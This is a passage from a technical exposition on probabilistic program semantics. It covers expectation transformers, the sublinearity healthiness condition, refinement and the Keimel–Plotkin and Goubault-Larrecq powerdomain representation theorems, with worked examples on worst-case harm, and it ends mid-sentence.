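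Some of this theory has machine-checked proofs. McIver and Morgan report that Joe Hurd and Orieta Celiku worked on formalising pGCL and its logic in HOL, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Hölzl formalised a related calculus for expected running times in Isabelle/HOL in 2016. In *Caesar*, Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026) observe that such projects concentrate on the theory of each calculus. These projects can prove that a rule such as Park induction is sound, whereas a tool that only applies the rule assumes this. Schröer and colleagues also cite formalisations of probabilistic programs in two other proof assistants, Rocq and Lean, but these cover neither nondeterminism nor unbounded loops.

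Caesar verifies individual programs. The user writes the program, the function whose expected value is to be bounded, a proposed bound, and a candidate $I$ for each loop. Caesar turns the required inequalities into a logical formula, and the automatic solver Z3 searches for a state that violates them. For the hazard loop, the user would declare an upper bound of 0.17 and mark the choice of hazard as angelic, so that Caesar takes the maximum. When the program and the functions are linear, the check is decidable for several loop rules, including Park induction.

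In one case study, a protocol sends $n$ packets over a channel that loses each transmission with probability 0.01, and gives up if any packet is lost $t$ times in a row. Caesar checks that the probability of failure is at most $1-(1-0.01^t)^n$, with one proof for all values of $n$ and $t$. A model checker, which explores a program's states exhaustively, needs fixed values of $n$ and $t$ to get a finite model. Caesar can also pass suitable programs to the model checker Storm to compute expected values.

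Caesar supports lower bounds, expected running times and programs that mix demonic and angelic choices. It has separate loop rules for least and greatest fixed points, and warns users about unsound combinations, such as using Park induction to prove a lower bound on a least fixed point. If a proof fails, Caesar can identify a candidate that is not inductive, as with the value 0.5 for "safe". The user still has to find a better candidate, although Schröer and colleagues plan to automate part of this search, including with language models.

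An expectation transformer handles one function at a time, which is awkward for claims about a whole distribution. In *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*, Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2025) instead prove statements of the form "if the initial distribution satisfies $\varphi$, every possible final distribution satisfies $\psi$". Their main example is an adversarial version of John von Neumann's method for getting fair flips from a biased coin. In each round an adversary picks a bias $p$ between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, and the program flips the coin twice. Heads then tails counts as heads, tails then heads counts as tails, and any other result leads to another round. Both deciding results have probability $p(1-p)$, so the output is exactly fair whichever biases the adversary picks.

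Zilberstein and colleagues prove this and termination in a single derivation. Their loop rule requires that each round end the loop with at least some fixed positive probability, here $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, and that the distribution of results have the desired form whenever the loop ends. With pre-expectations, heads and tails would need separate calculations. The same rule applies to the hazard loop. If a round ends the loop, the probability that it ended in an accident is at most $0.02/0.118$, and every round ends the loop with probability at least 0.109, so both the bound and termination follow.

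Another case study is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. It repeatedly picks a violated clause of three variables and sets those variables at random. An adversary chooses which violated clause comes next, so the termination proof covers every heuristic for choosing one. The current values must differ from any fixed solution on at least one variable of the violated clause, and the random values match that solution on all three with probability at least 1/8. Each round therefore has at least a 1/8 chance of moving closer to the solution, and the program ends with probability 1 if a solution exists.

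Demonic Outcome Logic also treats divergence differently from $wp$. It treats a run that may never end as if it could produce any result, so a program that hangs cannot pass a test for low harm. The logic has no computer implementation yet, and the paper does not establish whether its rules can prove every true statement of this form, even for programs without loops.

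## Which expectation transformers come from programs?

The pGCL rules give every program an expectation transformer, but many expectation transformers don't come from any program. For example, no program can guarantee an expected payoff of 5 when the payoff is at most 1 in every final state. In *Probabilistic Predicate Transformers*, Morgan, McIver and Seidel (1996) looked for conditions that pick out the transformers that do come from programs, and a single inequality is enough. The result resembles the correspondence between credal sets and lower expectations, except that here the functions cannot be negative and the total mass may be less than one.

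### Programs as sets of subdistributions

*Probabilistic models for the guarded command language* (He, Seidel and McIver, 1997) gives the language a relational model, in which a program maps each initial state $s$ to a set $R(s)$ of subdistributions over final states. Each $\mu$ in $R(s)$ is one result that the adversary can bring about, and any mass missing from $\mu$ is the probability that the program never terminates.

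If a variable $x$ can only end as 0 or 1, a subdistribution is a point $(a,b)$ in the triangle given by $a,b\ge 0$ and $a+b\le 1$, where $a$ is the probability that $x$ ends as 0 and $b$ is the probability that it ends as 1.

| Program | Possible points $(a,b)$ | Guaranteed value of $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x:=0$ | $(1,0)$ only | $f(0)$ |
| $x:=0\ \sqcap\ x:=1$ | all with $a+b=1$ | $\min\{f(0),f(1)\}$ |
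| $x:=0$ with probability 1/2, otherwise loop forever | all with $a\ge 1/2$ | $f(0)/2$ |
| loop forever | the whole triangle | 0 |

Each set must be non-empty, convex, closed and upward closed. Non-emptiness means the program does something from every initial state, even if it only runs forever. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so a program with an empty set would guarantee any payoff. Meinicke and Hayes (2006), in *Algebraic Reasoning for Probabilistic Action Systems and While-Loops*, allow such "miraculous" programs to model guards, which block a branch unless a condition holds. In a demonic choice between a blocked branch and a branch worth $v$, the minimum of $\infty$ and $v$ is $v$, so the blocked branch does not affect the result.

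As with credal sets, convexity lets the adversary randomise between options, and closedness lets the adversary attain the worst case.

Upward closure means that if $\mu$ is in the set and $\nu$ gives every final state at least as much probability as $\mu$, then $\nu$ is in the set too. The model therefore treats a run that may never end as a run that may do anything. In the third row of the table, the set includes $(1/2,1/2)$, although that program never sets $x$ to 1. The points added by upward closure do not affect the guaranteed value, because raising probabilities cannot lower the expectation of a nonnegative function. But when we take the largest expected harm over such a set, an endless run counts as if it ended in the most harmful state.

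Zilberstein and colleagues accept this loss of precision because they need upward closure to define loops. One can cut a loop off after $n$ passes and replace the rest with "loop forever". The resulting sets shrink as $n$ grows, and the set for the whole loop is their intersection. On a finite state space, closedness ensures that this intersection is not empty.

### The healthiness condition

Fix an initial state $s$ and write $\varphi(f)$ for the guaranteed value of $f$ from there, so that $\varphi(f)=\min_{\mu\in R(s)}\mu\cdot f$. For all nonnegative functions $f,g$ and nonnegative constants $c_1,c_2,c$, every program satisfies

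$$c_1\varphi(f)+c_2\varphi(g)\ominus c\ \le\ \varphi(c_1f+c_2g\ominus c).$$

The symbol $\ominus$ is truncated subtraction, $x\ominus y=\max(x-y,0)$, which one carries out after the additions. To prove the inequality, let $\mu$ be a member of $R(s)$ that attains the value on the right, and let $|\mu|$ be its total mass. Since $|\mu|\le 1$,

$$\mu\cdot(c_1f+c_2g\ominus c)\ \ge\ c_1\,\mu\cdot f+c_2\,\mu\cdot g-c\,|\mu|\ \ge\ c_1\varphi(f)+c_2\varphi(g)-c.$$

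The value on the right of the condition is also nonnegative, so it is at least the truncated difference.

Dijkstra used the term "healthiness condition" for a property that the transformers of all programs share. McIver and Morgan call this one "sublinearity", because the combined values lie below the value of the combination. In convex analysis the word has the opposite meaning, and $\varphi$ is superlinear, like every lower expectation. Both conventions appear in the literature, so a theorem about "sublinear" transformers may use either inequality. Cock (2014), in *Theory Transformers*, follows McIver and Morgan and calls demonic programs sublinear and angelic ones superlinear. Keimel (2015), in *Healthiness conditions for predicate transformers*, calls the angelic ones sublinear, and *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* also uses the word in the convex-analysis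 sense.

Several familiar properties follow from the condition:

- Scaling: $\varphi(cf)=c\,\varphi(f)$ for $c\ge 0$. The condition gives $\varphi(cf)\ge c\,\varphi(f)$. For $c>0$, applying it to $cf$ with the factor $1/c$ gives the reverse inequality. For $c=0$ we need $\varphi(0)=0$, which follows from $\varphi(0)=\varphi(2\cdot 0)=2\varphi(0)$ if $\varphi(0)$ is finite.
- Monotonicity: if $f\le g$, then $g-f$ is nonnegative, so $\varphi(g)\ge\varphi(f)+\varphi(g-f)\ge\varphi(f)$.
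- Feasibility: $\varphi(f)\le\max f$. With $M=\max f$, the condition gives $\varphi(f)\ominus M\le\varphi(f\ominus M)=\varphi(0)=0$.

In Meinicke and Hayes's extended model, $\varphi(0)=\infty$ is the other solution of $\varphi(0)=2\varphi(0)$, and it belongs to the program with the empty set.

The condition also replaces Dijkstra's rule that a program without probabilities guarantees two properties together if it guarantees each separately. McIver and Morgan show that this rule fails for programs with probabilities, using a program that picks A, B or C with probability 1/3 each. It achieves "not A" and "not C" with probability 2/3 each, but both together with probability only 1/3. Setting all three constants in the condition to 1 gives a weaker rule that does hold. If a program guarantees two properties with probabilities $p$ and $q$, it guarantees both together with probability at least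 $p+q-1$. For example, a controller that prevents fires with probability at least 0.99 and leaks with probability at least 0.98 prevents both with probability at least 0.97, however fires and leaks are related.

### Functionals that no demonic program has

The functional $\varphi(f)=\max\{f(0),f(1)\}$ is monotone, respects scaling and never exceeds the maximum of $f$. But $\varphi$ takes the value 1 on $(1,0)$, on $(0,1)$ and on their sum, the constant function 1. The condition with $c_1=c_2=1$ and $c=0$ would therefore require $2\le 1$, so no demonic program has this transformer, which belongs to angelic choice.

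The functional $\varphi(f)=\min\{f(0),2f(1)\}$ is harder to rule out. It is monotone, respects scaling, never exceeds the maximum of $f$, and satisfies the condition whenever $c=0$. But no program has this transformer, because it would have to let the adversary choose between setting $x$ to 0 and setting $x$ to 1 with "probability" 2. The condition fails when $c=1$. Since $\varphi(2,1)=2$, it requires $\varphi((2,1)\ominus 1)$ to be at least 1, but $(2,1)\ominus 1=(1,0)$ and $\varphi(1,0)=0$.

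If a function is at least $c$ everywhere, subtracting the constant $c$ from it lowers its expectation under $\mu$ by $c|\mu|$, where $|\mu|$ is the total mass of $\mu$. The condition on $\varphi$ allows the worst-case expectation to fall by at most $c$, so every $\mu$ that can determine the minimum has mass at most one. Requiring only $\varphi(1)\le 1$ would be too weak, because $\min\{f(0),2f(1)\}$ satisfies this even though its second term has mass two.

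Cock splits the condition into three parts that are easier to check for each program construct: scaling, the inequality $\varphi(f)+\varphi(g)\le\varphi(f+g)$, and the inequality $\varphi(f)\ominus 1\le\varphi(f\ominus 1)$. He gives a machine-checked proof that these parts, together with monotonicity and feasibility, imply the full condition.

### From the functional back to the set

On a finite state space, every transformer that satisfies the condition comes from exactly one program in the relational model. "Program" here means any behaviour that the model allows, whether or not it can be written in pGCL. Ying (2003), in *Reasoning about probabilistic sequential programs in a probabilistic logic*, describes the original proof as a topological argument combined with lemmas from linear programming. One can also prove the result by treating each initial state separately and using separating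 planes, as for credal sets.

Given $\varphi$, collect the subdistributions that respect its guarantees:

$$R_\varphi=\{\mu:\ \mu\cdot f\ge\varphi(f)\ \text{for every}\ f\ge 0\}.$$

This set is closed and convex because linear inequalities define it, and upward closed because the functions are nonnegative. The remaining step is to find, for each $f$, a member $\mu$ with $\mu\cdot f=\varphi(f)$. This step also shows that the set is not empty.

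Suppose first that $f$ is positive in every state. The condition makes $\varphi$ concave, so the region under its graph is convex and some plane touches it from above at $f$. The slopes of this plane are weights $\mu$ with

$$\varphi(g)\le\varphi(f)+\mu\cdot(g-f)\quad\text{for every } g\ge 0.$$

Taking $g=0$ gives $\mu\cdot f\le\varphi(f)$, and taking $g=2f$ gives $\varphi(f)\le\mu\cdot f$. The two are therefore equal, and the inequality becomes $\varphi(g)\le\mu\cdot g$ for every $g$. Each weight is nonnegative, because $\mu(x)\ge\varphi(1_x)\ge 0$, where $1_x$ is 1 at $x$ and 0 elsewhere. To bound the total mass, take a constant $c>0$ below every value of $f$. Then

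$$\varphi(f)-c\ \le\ \varphi(f-c)\ \le\ \mu\cdot f-c|\mu|\ =\ \varphi(f)-c|\mu|,$$

so $|\mu|\le 1$, and $\mu$ is a subdistribution in $R_\varphi$.

If $f$ is zero in some states, we apply this argument to $f+\varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon>0$. The condition gives $\varphi(f+\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\le\varphi(f)$, so $\varphi(f+\varepsilon)$ approaches $\varphi(f)$ as $\varepsilon$ tends to 0. The subdistributions found for $f+\varepsilon$ have a subsequence that converges to a member of $R_\varphi$, and this member attains $\varphi(f)$.

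Finally, suppose we start from a set $R$ that meets the four conditions. We must show that the set recovered from its functional contains no subdistribution outside $R$. Let $\nu$ be a subdistribution outside $R$, and let $R^\uparrow$ contain all weights that are at least as large in every state as some member of $R$, with no limit on the total mass. Since $R$ is upward closed, $\nu$ is not in $R^\uparrow$. Let $\mu^*$ be the point of $R^\uparrow$ nearest to $\nu$, and set $f=\mu^*-\nu$. As in the proof for credal sets, $\mu\cdot f\ge\mu^*\cdot f>\nu\cdot f$ for every $\mu$ in $R^\uparrow$. No value $f(x)$ can be negative, because raising $\mu(x)$ without limit would then make $\mu\cdot f$ arbitrarily low. So $f$ is a nonnegative function for which $\nu\cdot f$ is below the guaranteed value, and $\nu$ is not in the recovered set.

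For the third program in the table, $\varphi(f)=f(0)/2$. The function $(1,0)$ gives the constraint $a\ge 1/2$, and no other function adds a constraint, so we recover the set exactly. For the rejected functional $\min\{f(0),2f(1)\}$, the function $(2,1)$ gives the constraint $2a+b\ge 2$. This leaves only the point $(1,0)$, which gives the functional $f(0)$ instead of the original.

### Refinement

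Program $C'$ refines program $C$ if it guarantees at least as much for every function $f$ from every initial state, so $wp(C)(f)\le wp(C')(f)$. By the theorem, this holds exactly when, for each initial state, the set for $C'$ is contained in the set for $C$. So an implementation refines its specification when it does only what the specification permits.

Consider $x:=0\sqcap x:=1$, whose set contains every distribution on 0 and 1. A coin that sets $x$ to 1 with probability $p$ has the single point $(1-p,p)$, which lies in that set. So every coin refines the demonic choice, whatever its bias. Offering the adversary such a coin as a third option changes nothing, because

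$$\min\{f(0),\ f(1),\ (1-p)f(0)+p f(1)\}=\min\{f(0),f(1)\}.$$

For the same reason, choosing $x:=-y$ with probability 1/2 refines McIver and Morgan's program in which an adversary decides whether that probability is 1/3 or 3/4. Weighting 1/3 by 3/5 and 3/4 by 2/5 gives 1/2.

No physical coin is perfectly fair, so nobody can implement a specification that demands one. McIver and Morgan allow for this by writing a tolerance into the specification. They ask whether the implementation refines a coin within, say, 5 per cent of fair, and the answer is yes or no. Ying prefers to make refinement a matter of degree, measured by a number between 0 and 1 for how far one program refines another.

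Comparing programs only on events would miss some differences between them. Suppose program $C$ can produce the earlier hexagon of distributions on three states, and program $D$ the triangle inside it. The two sets have the same event bounds, so on events alone each program would refine the other. Suppose a second step then wins with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the state it starts from. The guaranteed probability of winning is 1/3 after $C$ but 5/12 after $D$, so replacing $D$ with $C$ would weaken the guarantee.

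Some laws for rearranging ordinary programs also fail when programs can make random choices. Without probabilities, a program that runs $A$ and then makes a demonic choice between $B$ and $C$ is equivalent to one that chooses at the start between "$A$ then $B$" and "$A$ then $C$". If $A$ flips a coin, the later choice is worse for us because the adversary can see the result first. Only moving the choice earlier is then a refinement. For this reason, Meinicke and Hayes had to replace several rules for transforming loops.

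Refinement preserves every lower bound on payoff, but it may not preserve an upper bound on harm if we count endless runs as harmless. "Loop forever" would then have expected harm 0, but every program refines it, including one that always causes an accident. If we instead assign each endless run the maximum harm, as in the hazard loop, refinement cannot raise the expected harm.

### Infinite state spaces and unbounded choice

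A program that lets an adversary set $x$ to any natural number always ends, and its worst-case expectation is $\varphi(f)=\inf_n f(n)$. This functional satisfies the healthiness condition, but no set in the relational model produces it. Along the sequence of point masses at $0, 1, 2, \ldots$, the probability of each state converges to 0, so a closed set that contains them all also contains the subdistribution with no mass. Upward closure then adds every other subdistribution, which gives the same set as a program that loops forever.

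The missing assumption is continuity, which requires $\varphi(f_k)$ to converge to $\varphi(f)$ whenever the functions $f_k$ have a common bound and increase to $f$ in every state. This is continuity from above for the upper expectation, with the signs reversed. The infimum violates this condition for the same reason that the supremum on the natural numbers is not continuous from above.

*An introduction to probabilistic predicate transformers* (McIver and Morgan, 1996) extended the finite theory to infinite state spaces. On a countable space, the representation theorem can be proved for bounded functions if continuity is added to the condition. The proof applies the finite theorem to functions that are zero outside a finite set of states. As that set grows, the subdistributions given by the theorem have a subsequence that converges in each state, and continuity ensures that the limit respects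 every guarantee.

*A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* requires the sets themselves to be closed in the product topology, which means closed under convergence in each state. This does not limit the number of strategies. The hazard loop's set is closed, even though the adversary has two options in each of infinitely many rounds and therefore uncountably many strategies.

McIver and Morgan allow only finite demonic choices in pGCL, which keeps its transformers continuous. Without continuity, the usual iteration for loops can have a limit below the correct value. Suppose an adversary sets $x$ to any natural number on the first pass of a loop, and each later pass subtracts 1 until $x$ reaches 0. The loop always ends, so the guaranteed probability of ending is 1. But for any number of passes, the adversary can pick an $x$ that needs more, so every step of the iteration gives 0 for the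 starting state, and the limit is also 0.

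## How does the correspondence work for recursion and infinite data?

The iteration for a loop starts from the function that is zero everywhere and improves it one round at a time. Recursive programs and infinite outputs need the same kind of approximation on larger state spaces. For example, a controller may write an endless log, but only a finite part of it exists at any time. Domain theory, which Dana Scott founded around 1970, includes such partial results among the states and orders them by the information they contain.

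### Partial results and their limits

We write $x\le y$ if $y$ contains all the information in $x$. For example, a log that so far consists of 0, 1 lies below every log that begins with 0, 1. A set is directed if it is non-empty and any two of its members have an upper bound in the set. A directed-complete partial order, or dcpo, is a partial order in which every directed set has a least upper bound. The finite and infinite sequences of 0s and 1s form a dcpo, in which each infinite sequence is the least upper bound of its finite beginnings.

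A map $\Phi$ between dcpos is Scott-continuous if it is monotone and preserves the least upper bounds of directed sets. A recursive definition is an equation $x=\Phi(x)$, and Scott continuity gives it a least solution. If the dcpo has a least element $\bot$, which stands for "no information yet", then

$$\bot\le\Phi(\bot)\le\Phi(\Phi(\bot))\le\cdots$$

is a directed set. Applying $\Phi$ to its least upper bound gives the least upper bound of the same chain without its first term, which is the same element. So the limit of the iteration solves the equation, and by induction every other solution lies above it.

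A set $U$ of states is Scott-open if it is upward closed and every directed set whose least upper bound is in $U$ has a member in $U$. The set of states in which the log contains a 1 is open, because a finite part of the log is enough to establish this and later entries cannot undo it. The set containing only the infinite log of 0s is not open, because no finite part of the log can establish that every entry is 0.

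A continuous valuation $\nu$ gives probabilities to the open sets only. It is monotone, gives the empty set 0, satisfies $\nu(U\cup V)+\nu(U\cap V)=\nu(U)+\nu(V)$, and preserves directed unions. The expectation of a nonnegative continuous function $f$ is

$$\int f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(\{f>t\})\,dt.$$

Valuations approximate one another too. Suppose a fair coin decides each entry of the log, and let $\nu_n$ give weight $2^{-n}$ to each sequence of length $n$. An open set $U$ that contains a sequence also contains all its extensions, so $\nu_n(U)$ never decreases as $n$ grows. The least upper bound of these valuations is the distribution of the infinite log. If a 1 in position $k$ causes harm $2^{-k}$, the expected harm after $n$ entries is $(1-2^{-n})/2$, which rises towards $1/2$ as $n$ grows.

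The smallest useful example is the flat domain with three states, undefined ($\bot$), safe and harm. $\bot$ lies below the other two, which are not comparable. A valuation of total mass one gives probability $a$ to safe, $b$ to harm and $1-a-b$ to $\bot$. These valuations correspond to the points $(a,b)$ of the triangle of subdistributions used earlier for programs, with the missing mass now placed at $\bot$. The valuation $(a,b)$ lies below $(a',b')$ if $a \le a'$ and $b \le b'$.

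A function on this domain is continuous exactly when its values on safe and harm are both at least as large as its value on undefined. A harm function therefore cannot assign more harm to an undefined result than to a safe one, which is how domain theory builds in the convention that divergence counts as zero harm.

### Cones instead of vector spaces

Let $\mathcal{L}X$ be the set of continuous functions from $X$ to $[0,\infty]$ with the Scott topology. The earlier proofs subtracted functions, but the difference of two functions in $\mathcal{L}X$ may not be in $\mathcal{L}X$. For example, on the flat domain, subtracting the function that is 1 on harm and 0 elsewhere from the constant 1 gives a function that is 1 on undefined and 0 on harm, which is not monotone and therefore not continuous. The sign rule $\underline{E}(f)=-\overline{E}(-f)$ also has no meaning here, so the upper expectation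 no longer determines the lower one.

The topology is also an obstacle to using the separation theorems of ordinary functional analysis, which apply to convex sets in vector spaces, usually with a Hausdorff topology. Every open set that contains $\bot$ contains every other state, so the state space is not Hausdorff. $\mathcal{L}X$ is not Hausdorff either, because every open set that contains a function also contains every larger function.

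$\mathcal{L}X$ is a cone. It has addition and multiplication by nonnegative numbers, with the usual laws, but its elements need not have negatives. Klaus Keimel proved versions of the Hahn–Banach theorem for cones, and Goubault-Larrecq (2025), in *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)*, builds on them. Keimel's sandwich theorem applies when addition and scaling are continuous in each argument separately. If $q$ is continuous and superlinear, $p$ is sublinear, and $q\le p$, then there is a continuous linear functional $\Lambda$ with

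$$q\le\Lambda\le p.$$

The upper functional $p$ need not be continuous or even monotone. When a compactness argument yields a linear functional that may not be continuous, Goubault-Larrecq therefore takes it as $p$, and the theorem gives a continuous linear functional below it.

It follows that if $A$ is a non-empty convex set and $U$ is a convex open set disjoint from $A$, some continuous linear $\Lambda$ is at most 1 on $A$ and greater than 1 on $U$. To prove this, for each $x$ let $p(x)$ be the infimum of the numbers $b>0$ for which $x/b$ lies in the closure of $A$, and let $q(x)$ be the infimum of those for which $x/b$ lies outside $U$. Then $p$ is sublinear because $A$ is convex, and $q$ is superlinear because $U$ is convex. The closure of $A$ lies outside $U$, so $q\le p$, and the earlier theorem gives $\Lambda$. Keimel also proved a strict version for a compact convex set and a disjoint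 closed convex set in a locally convex cone. A cone is locally convex if each neighbourhood of a point contains a convex open neighbourhood of that point.

### Three powerdomains

A powerdomain is a dcpo whose elements are sets of possible results. For programs with both probabilistic and non-probabilistic choice, Regina Tix, Keimel and Gordon Plotkin developed three versions, all made of non-empty convex sets of valuations:

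| Powerdomain | Sets | Order | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, or Hoare | closed | inclusion | supremum, sublinear |
| Upper, or Smyth | compact and upward closed | reverse inclusion | infimum, superlinear |
| Convex, or Plotkin | intersections of a closed set with a compact upward-closed set | both orders together | both |

Closed sets are downward closed because their complements are open. Goubault-Larrecq calls the supremum a "lower" prevision and the infimum an "upper" one, after the powerdomains, which is the reverse of Walley's usage. For a harm function, the worst case is the supremum, so it comes from the lower powerdomain.

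Suppose an adversary chooses between two programs, $A$ and $B$. Each ends safely with probability $a$, ends in harm with probability $b$, and otherwise runs forever, which we call undefined. The point $(a,b)$ is $(0.9,0.02)$ for $A$ and $(0.7,0.05)$ for $B$. Let $f$ be 0 on undefined, $s$ on safe and $t$ on harm.

The lower powerdomain represents the choice by all points that lie below some mixture of $A$ and $B$. Its functional is

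$$F^+(f)=\max\{0.9s+0.02t,\ 0.7s+0.05t\}.$$

The worst-case probability of harm is therefore 0.05. The set also contains $(0,0)$, which represents the program that always runs forever, so the worst-case probability of a safe end is 0.

The upper powerdomain uses all points that lie above some mixture, and its functional $F^-$ takes a minimum instead of the maximum. This set guarantees a safe end with probability at least 0.7. But it contains $(0.7,0.3)$, so it allows harm with probability up to 0.3, which is $B$'s 0.05 probability of harm plus the 0.25 probability that $B$ runs forever.

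The convex powerdomain keeps only the line segment from $A$ to $B$, together with both functionals. The probability of harm is then between 0.02 and 0.05, and the probability of a safe end is between 0.7 and 0.9.

The convex powerdomain can enlarge the original set, because its sets are also order-convex, meaning that they contain everything that lies between two of their points in the order. For example, the mixtures of $(0.5,0.02)$ and $(0.9,0.05)$ form a segment. The second point lies above the first, so the powerdomain replaces the segment with the whole rectangle between these two corners, including $(0.5,0.05)$, which no mixture produces. Neither functional changes, because every function in $\mathcal{L}X$ has its smallest expectation at the lower corner and its largest at the upper one. A contract that costs its issuer 1 after harm and earns 1 after a safe end would distinguish the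 two sets, since the largest expected loss is $-0.48$ on the segment and $-0.45$ on the rectangle. But $\mathcal{L}X$ excludes this loss because it is lower on safe than on undefined.

Recursion also starts from different sets in the lower and upper powerdomains. For the earlier hazard loop, iteration in the lower powerdomain starts from the single point $(0,0)$ and the sets grow, so the largest probability of harm rises from 0 towards 0.1695. In the upper powerdomain, iteration starts from the whole triangle and the sets shrink, so the largest probability of harm falls from 1 towards 0.1695. The two limits agree because the loop terminates with probability 1.

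### The inequality that links the pair

In the convex powerdomain the two functionals must describe the same set. Goubault-Larrecq calls a suitable pair a "fork" and requires that, for all $h$ and $h'$ in $\mathcal{L}X$,

$$F^-(h+h')\ \le\ F^-(h)+F^+(h')\ \le\ F^+(h+h').$$

He attributes the condition to Walley and notes that Keimel and Plotkin found it independently. Every set of valuations satisfies it. The expectation of $h+h'$ under any member is at most that member's expectation of $h$ plus the largest expectation of $h'$ over the set, and taking the infimum over the members gives the left-hand inequality. Setting $h=0$ or $h'=0$ shows that $F^-\le F^+$.

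The requirement $F^-\le F^+$ alone would be too weak. On the flat domain, let $F^-(f)=\min\{s,t\}$ and $F^+(f)=(s+t)/2$. Each is the functional of some set, and the minimum never exceeds the average. But under $F^-$, termination is certain and the adversary can reduce the probability of a safe end to 0, so harm must be able to reach probability 1. Under $F^+$, harm has probability at most 1/2. The condition excludes this pair. If $h$ is 1 on safe, $h'$ is 1 on harm, and both are 0 elsewhere, the left-hand inequality becomes $1\le 0+1/2$, which is false.

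On a vector space of functions, the linking inequality follows from the sign rule. Superlinearity gives $F^-(h+h')+F^-(-h')\le F^-(h)$, and replacing $F^-(-h')$ by $-F^+(h')$ gives the left-hand inequality. The right-hand inequality follows from sublinearity in the same way. The linking inequality therefore keeps the part of the sign rule that still makes sense without negatives.

### Keimel and Plotkin's representation theorems

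In *Mixed Powerdomains for Probability and Nondeterminism* (2016), Keimel and Plotkin prove that functionals can replace the sets in all three powerdomains, for valuations of total mass at most one. Their state spaces are domains, meaning continuous dcpos. An element $x$ is way below $y$ if every directed set whose least upper bound is at least $y$ has a member that is at least $x$. A dcpo is continuous if the elements way below each $y$ form a directed set with least upper bound $y$. In the dcpo of logs, the finite beginnings of an infinite log are way below it.

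The representations of the lower and upper powerdomains hold on every domain. The convex case also needs coherence, which means that the intersection of two compact upward-closed sets is compact. On these spaces the results agree with Goubault-Larrecq's. The functionals are Scott-continuous and sublinear for the lower powerdomain, Scott-continuous and superlinear for the upper one, and linked pairs for the convex one. To keep the total mass at or below one, each functional must also satisfy

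$$F(1+h)\le 1+F(h).$$

For superlinear functionals, this is equivalent to the truncated-subtraction part of the healthiness condition for finite-state programs. Any $g$ satisfies $g\le 1+(g\ominus 1)$, so monotonicity gives $F(g)\le 1+F(g\ominus 1)$. Taking $g=1+h$ gives the converse.

The theorems for programs follow by applying this representation at each initial state. A state transformer is a Scott-continuous map that sends each initial state $x$ in $X$ to an element of the powerdomain over the final states $Y$. A predicate transformer $P$ sends each function $g$ on final states to a function on initial states. A state transformer defines a predicate transformer in which $P(g)(x)$ is the value at $g$ of the functional for $x$. Conversely, if $P$ is healthy, the representation theorem recovers the set for $x$ from the functional that sends $g$ to $P(g)(x)$. Keimel and Plotkin prove that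 the two descriptions are equivalent on the same spaces as before. In the convex case, the value at an initial state is the interval from the smallest expectation to the largest. They also prove versions with values between 0 and 1, which suit probabilities of harm.

Convex sets of valuations fit programs where the adversary decides without seeing later coin flips. Write $x+_r y$ for the program that runs $x$ with probability $r$ and $y$ otherwise, and $x\cup y$ for a choice without probabilities. The sets obey the law

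$$x+_r(y\cup z)=(x+_r y)\cup(x+_r z).$$

Keimel and Plotkin show that replacing this law by its counterpart, $x\cup(y+_r z)=(x\cup y)+_r(x\cup z)$, destroys the probabilities. The new law equates a choice made before a coin flip with one made after it. A choice between a program and itself changes nothing, so $(y+_{1/2}z)\cup(y+_{1/2}z)$ must equal $y+_{1/2}z$, a fair coin flip between $y$ and $z$. But expanding it by the new law gives $y$ with probability 1/4, $z$ with probability 1/4, and $y\cup z$ with probability 1/2. If $y$ is safe and $z$ always causes harm, the worst-case probability of harm would have to be both 1/2 and 3/4.

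### Goubault-Larrecq's isomorphism theorems

Goubault-Larrecq works with topological spaces that need not be dcpos, and he allows valuations whose total mass is unrestricted, at most one, or exactly one. He defines a map $r$ from a set of valuations to its functional and a map $s$ from functionals back to sets. For suprema, $s(F)$ contains every valuation whose expectations never exceed $F$, and for infima, every valuation whose expectations are never below $F$. For a pair of functionals, $s$ gives the set of valuations whose expectations lie between the two.

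If the sets need not be convex, the correspondence is a retraction, meaning that $r$ and $s$ are continuous and $r(s(F))=F$. Every functional therefore comes from a set, but several sets may give the same functional. For any such set $C$, $s(r(C))$ is the smallest convex set of the same kind that contains $C$. In the lower powerdomain, for example, it is the closed convex hull of $C$. When restricted to convex sets, $r$ and $s$ are inverses and preserve the order and the topology.

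The conditions on the space differ between the three cases:

| Functional | Mass unrestricted or at most one | Mass exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| Infimum | any topological space | any topological space |
| Supremum | $\mathcal{L}X$ locally convex | $\mathcal{L}X$ locally convex, with one of three further conditions |
| Linked pair | $\mathcal{L}X$ locally convex, addition almost open | the same, and $X$ compact |

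Addition is almost open if, for any open sets $U$ and $V$ in $\mathcal{L}X$, the functions that are at least $u+v$ for some $u$ in $U$ and $v$ in $V$ form an open set. The conditions are mild in practice. All locally compact spaces and all Polish spaces satisfy the conditions for suprema, even when the mass must be exactly one. A space satisfies the conditions for pairs if it is stably locally compact (locally compact, coherent and sober), and also compact when the mass must be exactly one. Goubault-Larrecq knows of no space for which $\mathcal{L}X$ fails to be locally convex.

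The proof that $r$ loses no information about convex sets resembles the finite one. If a valuation lies outside a closed convex set, Keimel's theorem separates the two with a continuous linear functional on valuations. In finite dimensions, such a functional is a dot product with some $f$. Here, a theorem of Schröder and Simpson shows that every continuous linear functional on the cone of all valuations is integration of exactly one function in $\mathcal{L}X$. The valuation and the set therefore have different expectations for some function on states, and $r$ records the difference.

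For suprema, the proof that $s$ is continuous uses von Neumann's minimax theorem. Suppose the set for $F$ contains a valuation that gives each of the functions $h_1,\dots,h_m$ an expectation above 1. We need to find such a valuation in the set for every functional close enough to $F$. For each weighted average of the $h_i$, that set contains a valuation that gives the average an expectation above 1, but the valuation may depend on the weights. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of finitely many of these valuations works for all weights, and so for each $h_i$. The mixture is in the set because the set is convex.

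The natural numbers show why suprema need closed sets but infima need compact ones. Suppose every set of numbers is open and an adversary can choose any number. The functional $\sup_n f(n)$ is Scott-continuous, so it belongs to the lower powerdomain, but $\inf_n f(n)$ is not, because it fails to preserve increasing limits, as we saw for programs. So when choice is unbounded, the iteration fails for a guaranteed payoff but still works for worst-case harm with divergence counted as zero.

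On a continuous dcpo, finite data approximate every functional in the lower powerdomain. Each is the least upper bound of a directed set of functionals of the form

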